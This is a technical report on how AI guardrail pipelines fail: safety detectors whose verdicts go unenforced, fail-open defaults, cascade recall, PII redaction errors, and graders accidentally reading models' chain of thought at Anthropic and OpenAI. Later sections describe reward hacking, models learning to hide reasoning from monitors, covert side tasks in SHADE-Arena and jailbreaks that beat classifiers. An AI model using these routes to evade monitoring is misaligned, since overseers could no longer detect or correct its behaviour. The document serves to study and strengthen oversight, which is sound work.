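The fallback suited detectors that return true when text is safe, but it would have reversed every decision for the many detectors that return true when text is dangerous. If the regex detector had returned a plain true for a match, the toolkit would have let every Social Security number through and blocked every clean reply.

A bug that blocked every harmless reply would have been worse but less dangerous, because it would have been noticed and fixed on the chatbot's first day. The structured record produced no visible symptom because the fallback mishandled only the rare reply that matched. A numeric result would also have failed visibly, since a risk score of 0.02 would have caused a harmless reply to be blocked.

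NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* shows how easily one toolkit can contain both conventions. One of its sample checks returns true when an output is safe, and another returns true when it finds a hallucination (an invented claim). Each convention is reasonable given the function's name, but a developer who copies the mapping of results to actions from one check to the other gets the opposite of the intended behaviour.

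NVIDIA removed the mapping and its fallback in version 0.24.0, later in 2026. Built-in guardrails now return one of three decisions: allow, block, or transform, which replaces part of the conversation. The detector's author, who is most likely to know what a result means, writes the decision where the code produces that result. A detector can still attach scores and categories as evidence, but NVIDIA tells developers not to base the decision on them. The software rejects some contradictions, such as an "allow" with replacement text. Code that still tries to attach an old mapping now causes an error, so an upgrade cannot silently discard the mapping.

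In the new design, the flow has to read the detector's decision and carry it out. Suppose the clinic's operator changes the phone-number check from blocking a reply to removing the number. The detector now returns "transform" and a clean version of the reply. But the old flow tests only whether the decision is "block", so it continues with the original reply, phone number included. NVIDIA instructs developers to fetch the replacement text explicitly and warns that streaming output paths do not apply such rewrites.

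Custom detectors can still return a plain true or false. The toolkit no longer interprets that value, so it has an effect only if a flow reads it. A developer who forgets to add that check to the flow gets the same result as before the repair, although the cause is now easier to see in the code.

### Decisions that do not stop anything

Even an explicit decision to block needs code that halts the process. NeMo Guardrails has a check in which a language model reviews a reply before it goes out. The toolkit also has a setting that makes guardrails signal a violation as an exception, a structured error that a program can handle. According to an older edition of NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the check's flow did not execute its stop instruction when this setting was on. An operator might well have turned the setting on to handle violations more carefully, but doing so would have weakened the check.

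The changelog copied by GitPedia lists two fixes from November 2025 for guardrails that run in parallel. One ensured that a policy violation set the flag that signals the rest of the system to stop, and the other did the same for guardrails that report violations as exceptions. It is unclear from the entries whether any content got through before the fixes, or how much. The fixes show that a stop instruction that works in one mode may need separate code and a separate test in another.

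### Scores and thresholds

A threshold has to suit the score that the detector returns. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a detector returns a safety score and the code blocks any reply that scores below 0.7. If a developer had returned the bare score and forgotten to attach a mapping, the old fallback would have applied a threshold of 0.5 and let through every reply that scored between 0.5 and 0.7. A quick test with an obviously dangerous reply, scoring perhaps 0.1, would not have revealed the mistake, because that reply would still have been blocked.

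Developers choose thresholds according to which error worries them more. For ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that browses the web and runs programs for its users, OpenAI set a biology classifier's threshold so that it recognised at least 95% of biology-related content. In testing, the classifier recognised 96.0% of this content (its recall), and 73.7% of its flags were correct (its precision). The incorrect flags, about a quarter of the total, were acceptable because a flag only sent the content to a second check.

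*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) studies defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. The study set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots, and then measured how many attacks succeeded. An operator who uses one of these classifiers with a different threshold should not expect the published refusal rate or level of protection.

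An unchanged threshold can also become wrong when the model changes. OpenAI uses probes, which it calls activation classifiers, on two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. It trains and tunes them separately for each model because the patterns of internal activity differ. If an operator replaced the model but kept the old classifier, the classifier would still return plausible scores between zero and one, and the threshold would still sort them, but the scores might no longer separate harmful replies from harmless ones.

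### Matches that the system only reports

Some guardrails return their findings and leave the response to the customer. Celigo, whose software moves records between business applications, offers one. According to Celigo, the guardrail returns a structured result for every record, with at least a true-or-false field named "flagged". Later steps in the customer's workflow have to read that field and reroute flagged records. If the customer adds the guardrail but no step that reads the field, every flagged record continues to its destination.

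For personal data, Celigo's result may also include a masked version of the text, which the customer then has to pass on in place of the original. Both versions are plausible text, so passing on the original by mistake raises no error.

There are good reasons to detect without blocking. An operator considering a new detector can run it on live traffic for a few weeks and count its false alarms before letting it block anyone. Some customers want to send flagged records to a colleague, which a built-in block would prevent. Problems arise when a trial setting becomes permanent, or when a manager sees a dashboard of detections and assumes that each one led to a block.

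Toolkits that enforce decisions can also report them without enforcing them. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 of its toolkit describe functions that check a message without generating a reply, and a server address that does the same for other programs. The program that requests the check then has to enforce the decision. Its developer has to write the code that withholds the message, and NVIDIA's tests of the toolkit cannot cover that code.

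When a product does act on a match, the action may depend on a setting for each rule. Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails* describes two settings for a forbidden keyword: "block", which rejects the request, and "mask", which replaces the matched word with asterisks. In Cloudera's examples, "jailbreak" is blocked and "api_key" is masked. Masking makes sense for a value that is itself the secret. It would do much less about a phrase such as "ignore all instructions", even when the detector matches it correctly, because the rest of the request would still reach the model. Masking the label "api_key" likewise hides the label but not necessarily the key that follows it.

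NeMo's regex guardrail responds differently depending on where it finds a match. A match in a user's message or in a reply leads to a refusal, but a match in a retrieved document removes only the passage that contains it, and the model answers from the remaining passages. NVIDIA notes that the check on retrieved documents works only in the LLMRails runtime. The IORails runtime has no retrieval step. An operator who changes runtimes for speed therefore has to check that the new one supports each guardrail's responses as well as its detector.

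### Errors, timeouts and unreadable answers

A check can also end without a usable result, and the pipeline then either fails open or fails closed. Developers sometimes choose between the two without realising it.

NVIDIA corrected several such defaults in version 0.24.0 of NeMo Guardrails. When the software failed to read a content-safety model's answer, it used to count the check as passed, and it now reports an error. The checking service used to return a pass when the requested kind of guardrail could not run on the supplied messages, and it now returns an error code. IORails now distinguishes a policy block from a guardrail that failed to run, and its checks on streamed replies fail closed if the detector fails.

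The first of these defaults could do a lot of damage after a routine upgrade. The software extracts a verdict from the content-safety model's answer, and if a newer model uses a different answer format, the software may fail to read any of its answers. The next release, 0.24.1, added support for the answers of Nemotron 3.5, a newer NVIDIA model. Under the older behaviour, an operator who moved to an unsupported model to get better detection might have turned the check off, because every unreadable answer would have counted as a pass, even if the model had recognised each harmful message correctly.

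An error code only helps if the calling program handles it correctly. A program that stops a message only when the answer is "blocked" will still let the message through when it receives one of the new error codes, much like a permit-biased enforcement point in OASIS's access-control standard. Version 0.24.1 also returns a distinct response when the server is too busy to run a check, so the caller has one more response to handle.

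NVIDIA's toolkit can send text to a commercial service from F5, a network security company. At least in this integration, the operator sets how often to retry and whether to fail open or closed if the service returns errors. Retries help with occasional faults. If each attempt fails independently 1% of the time, three attempts all fail about once in a million. Retries don't help during an outage, because every attempt fails for the same reason.

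The consequences of failing open and failing closed depend on how common harm is. In its tests of ChatGPT agent's two monitoring stages, OpenAI reported reliability above 99.9% for each, presumably meaning the share of checks that completed. A hypothetical service receives ten million messages a day, one in 10,000 of them harmful, and its check fails on 0.1% of all messages. That is 10,000 failed checks a day, including one on a harmful message on average. Failing closed blocks that message along with 9,999 harmless ones, while failing open lets all 10,000 through unchecked. With these numbers, many operators of an ordinary chatbot would choose to fail open, but few would for an agent that can delete a company's files.

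The calculation assumes that failures occur at random. If harmful messages are more likely to cause a failure, for instance because they are unusually long or oddly formatted, failing open lets more of them through than you would expect from the average failure rate. An attacker who discovers how to make the check fail can also do so deliberately to bypass it.

### Cascades

A careful check by a large model is slow and takes a lot of compute, so many pipelines use a cascade, in which a lighter check runs first and only some of the traffic goes on to the large model. The first check can take very little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a linear probe reading all 46 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. The model itself needs roughly 54 billion, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter, so the probe adds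 less than 0.001%.

In a simple cascade, the second stage sees only what the first stage flags, and the system blocks only what the second stage flags as well. A harmful item has to be recognised twice:

end-to-end recall = R₁ × R₂

Here R₁ is the first stage's recall on harmful items, and R₂ is the second stage's recall on the harmful items that the first stage sent on. When the first stage wrongly clears a harmful message, the message never reaches the better detector, so the loss cannot appear in the second stage's test results or logs.

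OpenAI published a recall figure for each of ChatGPT agent's two stages. The first, a topic classifier, detected 96.0% of biology-related content. The second, a reasoning model that classifies biology content as dangerous or not, detected 83.8% of the dangerous content in its test. Multiplying the two gives a combined recall of 80.4%. If both figures came from the same set of harmful items, the combined recall would be between 79.8% (if the stages missed entirely different items) and 83.8% (if the second stage also missed everything the first did).

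OpenAI tested the two stages on different sets, so the 80.4% is only an illustration. It tested the first stage on content that resembled ordinary traffic, and measured whether the stage recognised the topic, not the danger. It tested the second on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Recall could be higher than 80% on typical dangerous requests. It could be lower on requests that disguise their topic, because the first stage might not recognise them as biology.

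For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, OpenAI measured the two stages together. The first stage now consists of several topic classifiers for Sol and Terra. If any of them flags content, it goes to the second stage, a model trained to reason about safety policies. This raises R₁ but also increases the second stage's workload. OpenAI used a difficult test set of borderline real conversations, cases from its investigators, and synthetic examples.

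| Recall of the two stages together | Prompts | Model's replies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures are higher, presumably because the system checks each conversation twice, once on the prompt and once on the reply. In cybersecurity, the second check adds little. If the two checks missed cases independently, and the figures describe the same conversations, the share missed by both would be 25.1% × 20.2%, or about 5%, for an overall recall of 95%. The measured recall is 80.6%, so most conversations that get past the prompt check also get past the reply check, as expected when the same two stages perform both.

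OpenAI calls these figures end-to-end, but they measure only whether the monitoring system flags a conversation, so they would stay the same if a fault in the blocking code let every flagged reply through. A separate test included blocking. OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many forbidden requests, with which the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark when blocking was off. With the safeguards on, success fell to 10.0%, and after further changes to zero. That result applies to one attack. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours, and expects that more testing would find similar ones. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block those it received before launch. The stakes are higher with the newer GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) describes as its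 first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

Cascades can also let the first stage settle the easy cases in both directions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of detectors for Google's models, combines a probe with a more expensive language model by means of two thresholds. The system accepts the probe's verdict when its score is very low or very high, and asks the language model about scores in between. Let a be the share of harmful items that score below the lower threshold, b the share above the upper one, and r the language model's recall on the rest:

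end-to-end recall = b + (1 − a − b) × r

Suppose 5% of harmful items score below the lower threshold and 55% score above the upper one. The language model receives the remaining 40% and correctly flags 90% of them. Recall is then 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.9, or 91%. Even a perfect language model would raise recall only to 95%, because it never receives the 5% that score below the lower threshold. To catch those items, the operator has to lower that threshold and pay for more calls to the language model.

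The design works only if most of the probe's mistakes fall in the middle range, where its scores are uncertain. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM? (2025)* tested this on obfuscated (disguised) text. Its cascades send an item to the second stage when the first stage's score is within a set margin of the decision boundary. For example, a cascade with a boundary of 0.5 and a margin of 0.05 would send on only the items that score between 0.45 and 0.55.

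One cascade used a decision-tree classifier as the first stage and a small language model as the second. With a margin of 0.05, it sent 3.6% of items to the second stage and had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.35. Widening the margin to 0.25 raised the share sent on to 20% and F1 to 0.51. The published precision figures imply that recall rose from about 21% to 35%. Precision also improved slightly, so the extra recall did not come from flagging indiscriminately. In another of the study's comparisons, widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.35 raised the share of items sent on from 6% to 55% and improved F1 by 33 points.

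The first stage gave harmful items in the disguised text low scores, well outside the narrow margin, so the cascade treated them as settled. An operator who chose the margin on ordinary text would have seen low compute use and few errors, and would have had no reason to widen it. As a safeguard that adds little compute, operators can send a small random sample of settled items to the second stage. The share it flags estimates how much the first stage is missing, provided the sample is large enough to contain some harmful items.

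### Responses that depend on people

A block stops one message, but some policies also call for a response to the sender. In those cases, the system passes its flags to a review team, which may suspend the account or contact the police. OpenAI described such a process for ChatGPT agent in 2025. Automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, look for users who try to create a biological weapon. OpenAI bans these users and, in extreme cases, may notify law enforcement.

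OpenAI relies on this process as a backup for the automated block. If the monitors fail to stop a dangerous reply, the company expects to detect the misuse and respond before it leads to severe harm. This argument is somewhat persuasive for biological weapons, because OpenAI's threat model assumes that an attacker would need the model's help for weeks or months. It would be much weaker for harm that an attacker could cause within hours using a single answer.

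The process also depends on how many flags the reviewers can handle. A service might have a million conversations a day, of which 20 are dangerous. The detector flags 18 of the 20, along with 0.1% of the harmless conversations, or about 1,000. If the reviewers can read 200 conversations a day and pick them at random, they reach about a fifth of the flags and only three or four of the 18 dangerous conversations. The detector's recall is 90%, but the handoff failure rate is about 80% if the policy requires a review of every flag. Sorting the queue by score helps if dangerous conversations tend to score higher. Raising the threshold shortens the queue, but some dangerous conversations will drop out of it and count as the detector's misses.

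Policies for people tend to leave room for judgement, so an unreviewed flag is not always a failure. In its description for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says accounts that reach defined risk levels "may" go to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to manual review. Possible results range from extra monitoring and stricter blocking to suspension or a ban. Discretion is sensible because a virologist and an attacker can ask similar questions, and a wrongful ban or police report does harm. But an outsider who learns that OpenAI flagged an account and took no further action cannot tell from this policy whether the process failed or worked as intended. The description does not include figures for how many flagged accounts people review, or how quickly.

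The right response can also depend on who the user is. OpenAI gives vetted security researchers and life-science organisations some help that it blocks for everyone else, so the same flag on the same text should lead to a block for one account but not another. Individual members of the cybersecurity programme have to turn on stronger account security to keep access to the most capable models, and return to the default restrictions if they don't. If the enforcement point's record of who has access is out of date, it can refuse a legitimate researcher or help someone whose access has ended, even though the detector classified the text correctly.

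Sometimes the company that detects a problem cannot identify the person responsible. Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's application, and OpenAI may see only that company's account. That company can attach a safety identifier to each request, which lets OpenAI restrict one end user without affecting the others. If it does not, OpenAI can flag a request correctly but must then either act against the whole application or rely on the company to find the user.

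## Redactors: removing exactly what was found

Blocking requires only a yes or no from the detector, but redaction also requires the start and end of the match. Removing too little lets private data reach the user, while removing too much damages text that the detector never flagged.

### From spans to replaced text

Detectors of personal data usually describe each match as a span, which consists of a start position, an end position and a type, often with a confidence score. Positions count from zero, and the end is the first position after the match, so a span from 24 to 32 covers eight characters. Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* describes the redactor in Presidio, an open-source toolkit for finding and removing personal data. One of its examples uses the text "hello world, my name is Jane Doe. My number is: 034453334", which goes through four steps:

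1. The detector returns four spans: a name from 24 to 32, a first name from 24 to 28, a last name from 29 to 32, and a phone number from 48 to 57.
2. The redactor resolves the overlaps. The first and last names lie inside the full name, so it keeps only the full name.
3. The redactor looks up what to do with each remaining type. The example's settings mask the last four characters of a phone number with asterisks. They don't mention names, so the default applies, and the redactor replaces the name with a label for its type.
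4. The redactor returns `hello world, my name is <NAME>. My number is: 03445****`, and the application passes this text to the model, the user or a log.

Five of the nine digits are still visible. An operator may want this, for example so that customers can recognise their own number. But the clinic's rule forbids patients' phone numbers in replies, so the same setting there would cause a handoff failure on every match, even with each component working as configured.

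Presidio has three rules for overlapping spans. If two spans cover exactly the same text, the redactor uses the one with the higher score, and chooses arbitrarily if the scores are equal. If one span contains another, it uses the longer one, even if its score is lower. If two spans partly overlap, it replaces each of them and joins the results. In "I'm George Washington Square Park", with "George Washington" flagged as a person and "Washington Square Park" as a place, the output has a person label followed directly by a place label.

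These rules are safe as long as the redactor replaces every type with a label, because every flagged character disappears whichever span takes precedence. The choice of span matters when the redactor treats types differently. Presidio also offers hashing, encryption, partial masking and an operation called "keep", which leaves the match as it is. Suppose an operator replaces people's names but keeps the names of organisations, and a text mentions the "Jane Doe Clinic". The detector finds both the person and the organisation, but the overlap rule discards the person's span because it is shorter, so Jane Doe's name stays in the text.

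Ties can cause trouble too. Suppose two detectors flag the same nine digits with equal scores, one as a phone number and the other as a social security number. If the settings mask phone numbers partly and remove social security numbers completely, Presidio's arbitrary choice between them determines whether five digits remain. Protegrity, a data security company, has similar rules but takes the first span in a tie, which gives a repeatable result if the spans always arrive in the same order.

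Replacing one match also moves the text after it. Another Presidio example replaces both names in "My name is Bond, James Bond" with "BIP". The names span positions 11 to 15 and 17 to 27. The first replacement shortens the text by one character, so "James Bond" now spans 16 to 26. A redactor that used the original positions would leave the J and return "My name is BIP, JBIP". Working from the last span back to the first avoids this, since a replacement doesn't move the text before it.

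An operator can measure such errors character by character. Let F be the set of characters that the detector flagged and R the set that the redactor removed:

- leaked characters = F − R, those flagged but still present;
- excess characters = R − F, those removed but never flagged.

Redaction is exact when both sets are empty. In the faulty version of the Bond example, one of the 14 flagged characters leaks. A log that counts redactions would record two matches and two replacements, but it would not show the leaked J.

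### Positions counted in different units

A start position of 8 can refer to different places in the same text, because programs count text in different units. A code point is a character's number in Unicode. UTF-16 and UTF-8 are common ways to store text. UTF-16 uses one unit for most characters but two for an emoji, while UTF-8 uses one to four bytes per code point. A grapheme is what a reader sees as a single character, and it may consist of several code points.

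The text "🙂 Call 555-0142" contains one emoji before the number, which is enough to separate the units:

| Unit | Where developers meet it | Position of the phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Graphemes | Default in Microsoft's Language service | 7 to 15 |
| Code points | Python | 7 to 15 |
| UTF-16 units | JavaScript, Java, .NET | 8 to 16 |
| UTF-8 bytes | Text sent over a network | 10 to 18 |

Suppose a detector written in JavaScript reports the span 8 to 16 in UTF-16 code units, and a redactor written in Python reads those positions as code points. The redactor starts one character late and returns `🙂 Call 5<PHONE_NUMBER>`. The text is 15 code points long, but Python raises no error because it accepts a slice that ends beyond the end of a text. In a longer message, the redactor would also delete the character after the number. If the detector instead used code points and the redactor used UTF-16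 code units, the redactor would remove the space before the number and leave the last digit.

Leaving one digit visible does little harm, but the shift grows with every emoji before the number. After eight emoji, the redactor leaves all eight characters of the number and removes the eight that follow. The reader sees a complete phone number next to a label that marks a phone number as removed. Tests on plain English text would not reveal the fault, because all four units give the same positions in such text.

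Microsoft's *Multilingual and emoji support in Language service features* describes the units a cloud service uses to report positions in text. The service, which finds personal data among other things, counts graphemes by default, but a developer can request code points or UTF-16 units instead. Python counts code points, so a Python developer who keeps the default will get correct results with 🙂, which is one grapheme and one code point. "René" may cause an error if the é consists of an e and a separate accent, which together are one grapheme but two code points. In "René: 555-0142", the service would then report the phone number at 6 to 14, but the correct Python slice is 7 to 15, so the redactor would leave the final 2.

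The service also follows Unicode 8.0.0 for graphemes. Later versions group some emoji sequences differently, so a developer who counts graphemes with a newer library can still get a different count. Six Labors, which makes text and graphics software for .NET, blames most off-by-one errors with emoji, accents and complex scripts on the assumption that these units have equal counts.

A simple check catches nearly all of these errors. The redaction library maskme stores the matched text in each span and requires it to equal the slice of the source text between the start and end positions. In the emoji example, the detector's text is "555-0142" but the Python slice is "55-0142". A redactor that compares the two can stop before it sends anything. Microsoft's service also returns the matched text, so its customers can make the same comparison. The check misses an error only when the shifted slice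 happens to contain the same characters, as in a long row of identical digits.

### A second search for the same text

Some redactors ignore the detector's positions and search the text again. If the second search uses a different pattern, the two searches can find different matches. Suppose the clinic's detector accepts a space or a hyphen in a phone number, while the redactor's older pattern accepts only a hyphen. The detector flags "555 0142", the redactor finds nothing to replace, and the number goes out unredacted.

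The detector and redactor can end up using different patterns if, for example, the clinic detects numbers in its own software but redacts them with a cloud service. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* explains how Amazon's Bedrock guardrail service handles personally identifiable information (PII). Customers can add their own patterns, but these cannot use lookaround, which sets a condition on neighbouring text, such as "no digit immediately before this". A developer who copies a pattern into the service has to remove any such condition. The simplified pattern may match part of a long order number, so the service would mask digits that the original detector would have left alone.

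A second search with the same detector can also give a different result. Bedrock's built-in detector is a machine-learning model that relies on context, and AWS advises against sending it single words or short phrases. It might recognise a name in a full message but miss the same name if the redactor sends only the sentence around the match.

A redactor can also miss repeated text because of its replacement function. When given a string to find, JavaScript's `replace` changes only the first occurrence, while Python's changes all of them by default. If a patient's phone number appears in both the greeting and the signature, a JavaScript redactor that uses `replace` this way removes only the first, and a test message that contains the number once won't reveal the fault.

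Replacing every occurrence of a flagged string can remove too much. In "I am 40 years old and the clinic opened 40 years ago", a detector should flag the first "40 years" as an age and leave the second. A redactor that searches for the flagged words will remove both. Redacting the exact spans the detector reports avoids this problem, and also avoids missing repeated occurrences, provided the detector reports every match.

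Running the detector again on the redacted text will catch many leaks, but it will also raise some false alarms about correct redactions. For example, Bedrock recognises a credit card number even when only its last four digits are present, so it would flag a receipt on which a shop had deliberately left those digits.

### Copies that keep the original

By the time a redactor returns a clean text, the pipeline usually holds several copies of the original. For each type of personal data, Bedrock customers can choose to block the text, mask the match or only report it, and they can choose differently for prompts and replies. Masking replaces the match with its type, such as {EMAIL}. AWS lists where masking applies.

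| Copy of the text | Content when the customer has chosen masking |
|---|---|
| Prompt that the model receives | Masked |
| Reply that the application receives | Masked |
| Input field of the log of model calls, if the customer has turned logging on | Original |
| "match" field in the guardrail's report to the application | Original value of the match |
| Arguments of tool calls, tool results and tool definitions | Original, because the filter does not check them |

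The log keeps the unmodified request whatever the guardrail does. AWS refers customers to a separate feature, with its own settings, for masking sensitive data in logs. An operator who adds a custom pattern to the guardrail therefore has to think about the log as well.

The "match" field contains the original value by design, so that the customer's application can use it, for instance to compare a detected email address with the one on the user's account. This becomes a risk if a developer saves the guardrail's entire report for debugging, because the saved file then contains the items that the guardrail removed, labelled by type, and may be more sensitive than the conversations themselves.

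Operators have a reason to keep the original text somewhere. A reviewer who sees only {NAME} cannot tell whether the detector recognised a patient's name or mistook a drug's name for one, so without the originals the operator could not measure false alarms. Storing them where few people can read them, and only for a short time, meets that need at lower risk than a general log that every engineer can open.

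Some components, like Celigo's guardrail, leave the customer to act on what they detect. deepset's *Presidio* describes another, for Haystack, a framework for building search and question-answering applications. The component stores the types, positions and scores of Presidio's matches in each document's metadata, but leaves the text unchanged. Without a separate redactor, each document keeps its personal data, along with metadata showing where to find it.

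Some replacements also let others recover the original value. Presidio can replace a detected value with a hash, and because equal values get equal hashes, analysts can still count distinct callers. But a seven-digit phone number has only ten million possible values, so anyone can hash them all and find the one that matches, unless the software mixes a secret into the calculation. Streaming replies word by word creates another problem, because the application cannot withdraw text the user has already read.

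### Withholding the chain of thought from graders

AI companies need another kind of redactor when they train their models. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An attempt is called an episode or a trajectory, and the grader may be ordinary code or another language model. Before answering, the model reasons through the task in text called a chain of thought, which several companies try to keep from the grader.

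Keeping a model's reasoning from the grader should be easier than redacting phone numbers, because the model writes its reasoning in a marked part of its output and nobody has to recognise it. The software only has to leave that part out of what the grader receives in every training environment (a type of task together with the code that runs and scores it), but Anthropic and OpenAI have both failed to do so.

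OpenAI wants to withhold a model's reasoning from graders and aims to avoid strong training pressure on it, because its monitor depends on informative, readable text. The monitor reads chains of thought to find reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, and other misbehaviour. In OpenAI's 2025 study *CoT Monitoring*, the language model GPT-4o, with a simple prompt, monitored a more capable model during training and performed much better with the reasoning than with only the model's actions and outputs. OpenAI says the tasks gave the model unfinished code and asked it to make all the tests pass. The monitor was good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. During this training the model also discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all the environments.

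Suppose the grader also reads the model's reasoning, and gives a low score whenever the model writes that it will skip a test. The model can raise its score by solving the task honestly or by skipping the test without mentioning it. If the grader can't detect the skipped test in the code, it rewards both equally. Training may then teach the model to keep skipping tests but no longer mention it in its reasoning.

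How much this matters depends on how much the reasoning reveals. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, expresses little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text gives a complete and accurate account of how it reasons. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that if a model leaves a subject out of its reasoning text, it probably can't think about that subject in many successive steps, so complicated hidden plans should be harder for it than open ones. Reasoning text is therefore still useful to monitors, though less so against simple misbehaviour that needs no planning.

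### Anthropic's disclosures

The first of Anthropic's known incidents involved Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report* quotes the company's acknowledgement that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI risk, attributes this to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid such training. By December 2025, Anthropic had added a paragraph to the documentation of Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

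Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that the reward had by mistake taken the reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. These episodes all involved simulated users who requested long reports on topics related to misuse, and a disproportionate share of them occurred in the later parts of training.

The April update on Mythos Preview disclosed a much larger technical error, which had let the reward code read the chain of thought in a number of environments. It affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. These covered computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The same error had affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6,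 but Anthropic gave no separate percentages for those models. The February figure for Opus 4.6 therefore covered only the smaller of two errors in its training.

Anthropic does not know how much the exposure changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or reason invisibly. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Among runs with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The increase could also come from the model's greater general ability.

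In a related change, Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on had mentioned the secret side task in 26% of SHADE-Arena runs, down from 74% for Opus 4.5. In February, Anthropic suggested that the drop might be due to training on earlier models' reasoning and to the model sometimes reasoning in its visible replies. The larger error is now another possible cause, but the published results aren't enough to separate the three.

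Anthropic also checked whether its models hide information in the wording of their reasoning. For Opus 4.6, researchers trained one copy of the model on original reasoning texts and another on paraphrases, which would destroy most hidden codes. The two copies solved mathematics problems about equally well, and a similar test on Mythos Preview gave the same result. This is good evidence against secret codes in mathematical reasoning, but it has little bearing on the accidental exposure. The most likely effect of that exposure is that a model stops mentioning certain things, and a paraphrase cannot restore what the original leaves out.

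### Whether Anthropic could have found the error sooner

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after the first technical error. Redwood worries less about the damage to these models than about similar mistakes when models are more dangerous and AI systems do more of the development work with less human attention.

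Redwood guesses, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups at Anthropic built environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It suggests that a person could have found the larger error by reading the exact input to the reward code in 100 randomly chosen episodes. With 8% of episodes exposed, the chance that such a sample would miss all of them is about 1 in 4,000 (0.92 to the power of 100). But that person would have to know that reasoning text did not belong in the input, which is less certain if the company had not communicated the rule clearly.

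The same audit would almost certainly have missed the smaller error. With 0.01% of episodes exposed, a sample of 100 would include an exposed episode in only about one of every 100 audits. For a 95% chance of finding one, an auditor would need to sample about 30,000 episodes. Redwood thinks even this small exposure could have affected behaviour because so much of it came late in training, and suggests focusing some of the checks on that period. If an error affects every episode in a faulty environment, reading one episode from each environment would also find rare cases that a random sample misses.

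Redwood also proposes changing the reasoning in a recorded episode, leaving everything else the same, and running the grader again. If the score changes by more than the grader's normal variation, the reasoning is reaching the grader. Software can run this test on a large scale. The test can miss a grader that receives the reasoning but happens to ignore it in the sampled episodes, a case that inspecting the grader's input would catch.

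Redwood estimates that finding the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken someone a few hours, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of weeks. Redwood made these estimates from outside the company, without having seen its systems. Even if the work took ten times as long, it would cost little compared with training a leading model.

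A reader of the forum version, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, objected that the exposure should have had no effect, because in office work or computer use the grader checks only whether the model completed the task. Another participant replied that a grading model's instructions may well include general rules of conduct, and that even a grader focused on the task might mark down a stated intention to cheat. Both can be right about different environments. Code that only compares a finished spreadsheet with the correct one gives the same score whatever the model wrote beforehand. A preference model's score can depend on anything in its input, and Anthropic confirmed that some preference models did receive the reasoning. It has not published how the 8% divides between these two kinds of grader.

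Despite its criticism, Redwood doesn't treat the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company's safety argument for Mythos Preview did not rely much on readable reasoning. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt believes that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, but he doesn't consider the accidents the main cause. He guesses that Anthropic's models don't separate reasoning from replies very sharply, so training on replies also changes the reasoning.

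The problem continued after April. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, as summarised by the online brokerage Webull, estimated that reasoning had leaked into the reward calculation in at least 2.7% of episodes for the newer models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic aims to bring the figure below 0.1% with new controls. That target is ten times the level of the error it disclosed in February. Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report covers events only up to 15 July, so it could not yet show whether the controls would meet the target.

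### OpenAI's scan and its tests

When Redwood criticized Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. Later in 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake as Anthropic. It had built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought and used it to scan earlier training runs. OpenAI found that grading models had read the reasoning during part of the RL training of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories.

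Developers can miss such errors because a run with exposed reasoning finishes normally and produces a capable model. The scan addressed this weakness, and running it on new training runs should also catch a repeat before the company releases the model.

OpenAI then investigated whether the exposure had made the models harder to monitor, and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the evidence, which came from several tests:

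- OpenAI compared the scores of graders that could read the reasoning with the scores of graders that could not. The two agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly.
- It tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning, through the affected stages of training. The score stayed fairly constant.
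- It trained GPT-5.4 Instant again, and the comparison showed no effect on the monitorability score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, it deliberately let graders read the reasoning. Various amounts of training failed to change the properties of the reasoning that it measured. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples than the training of any affected released model.

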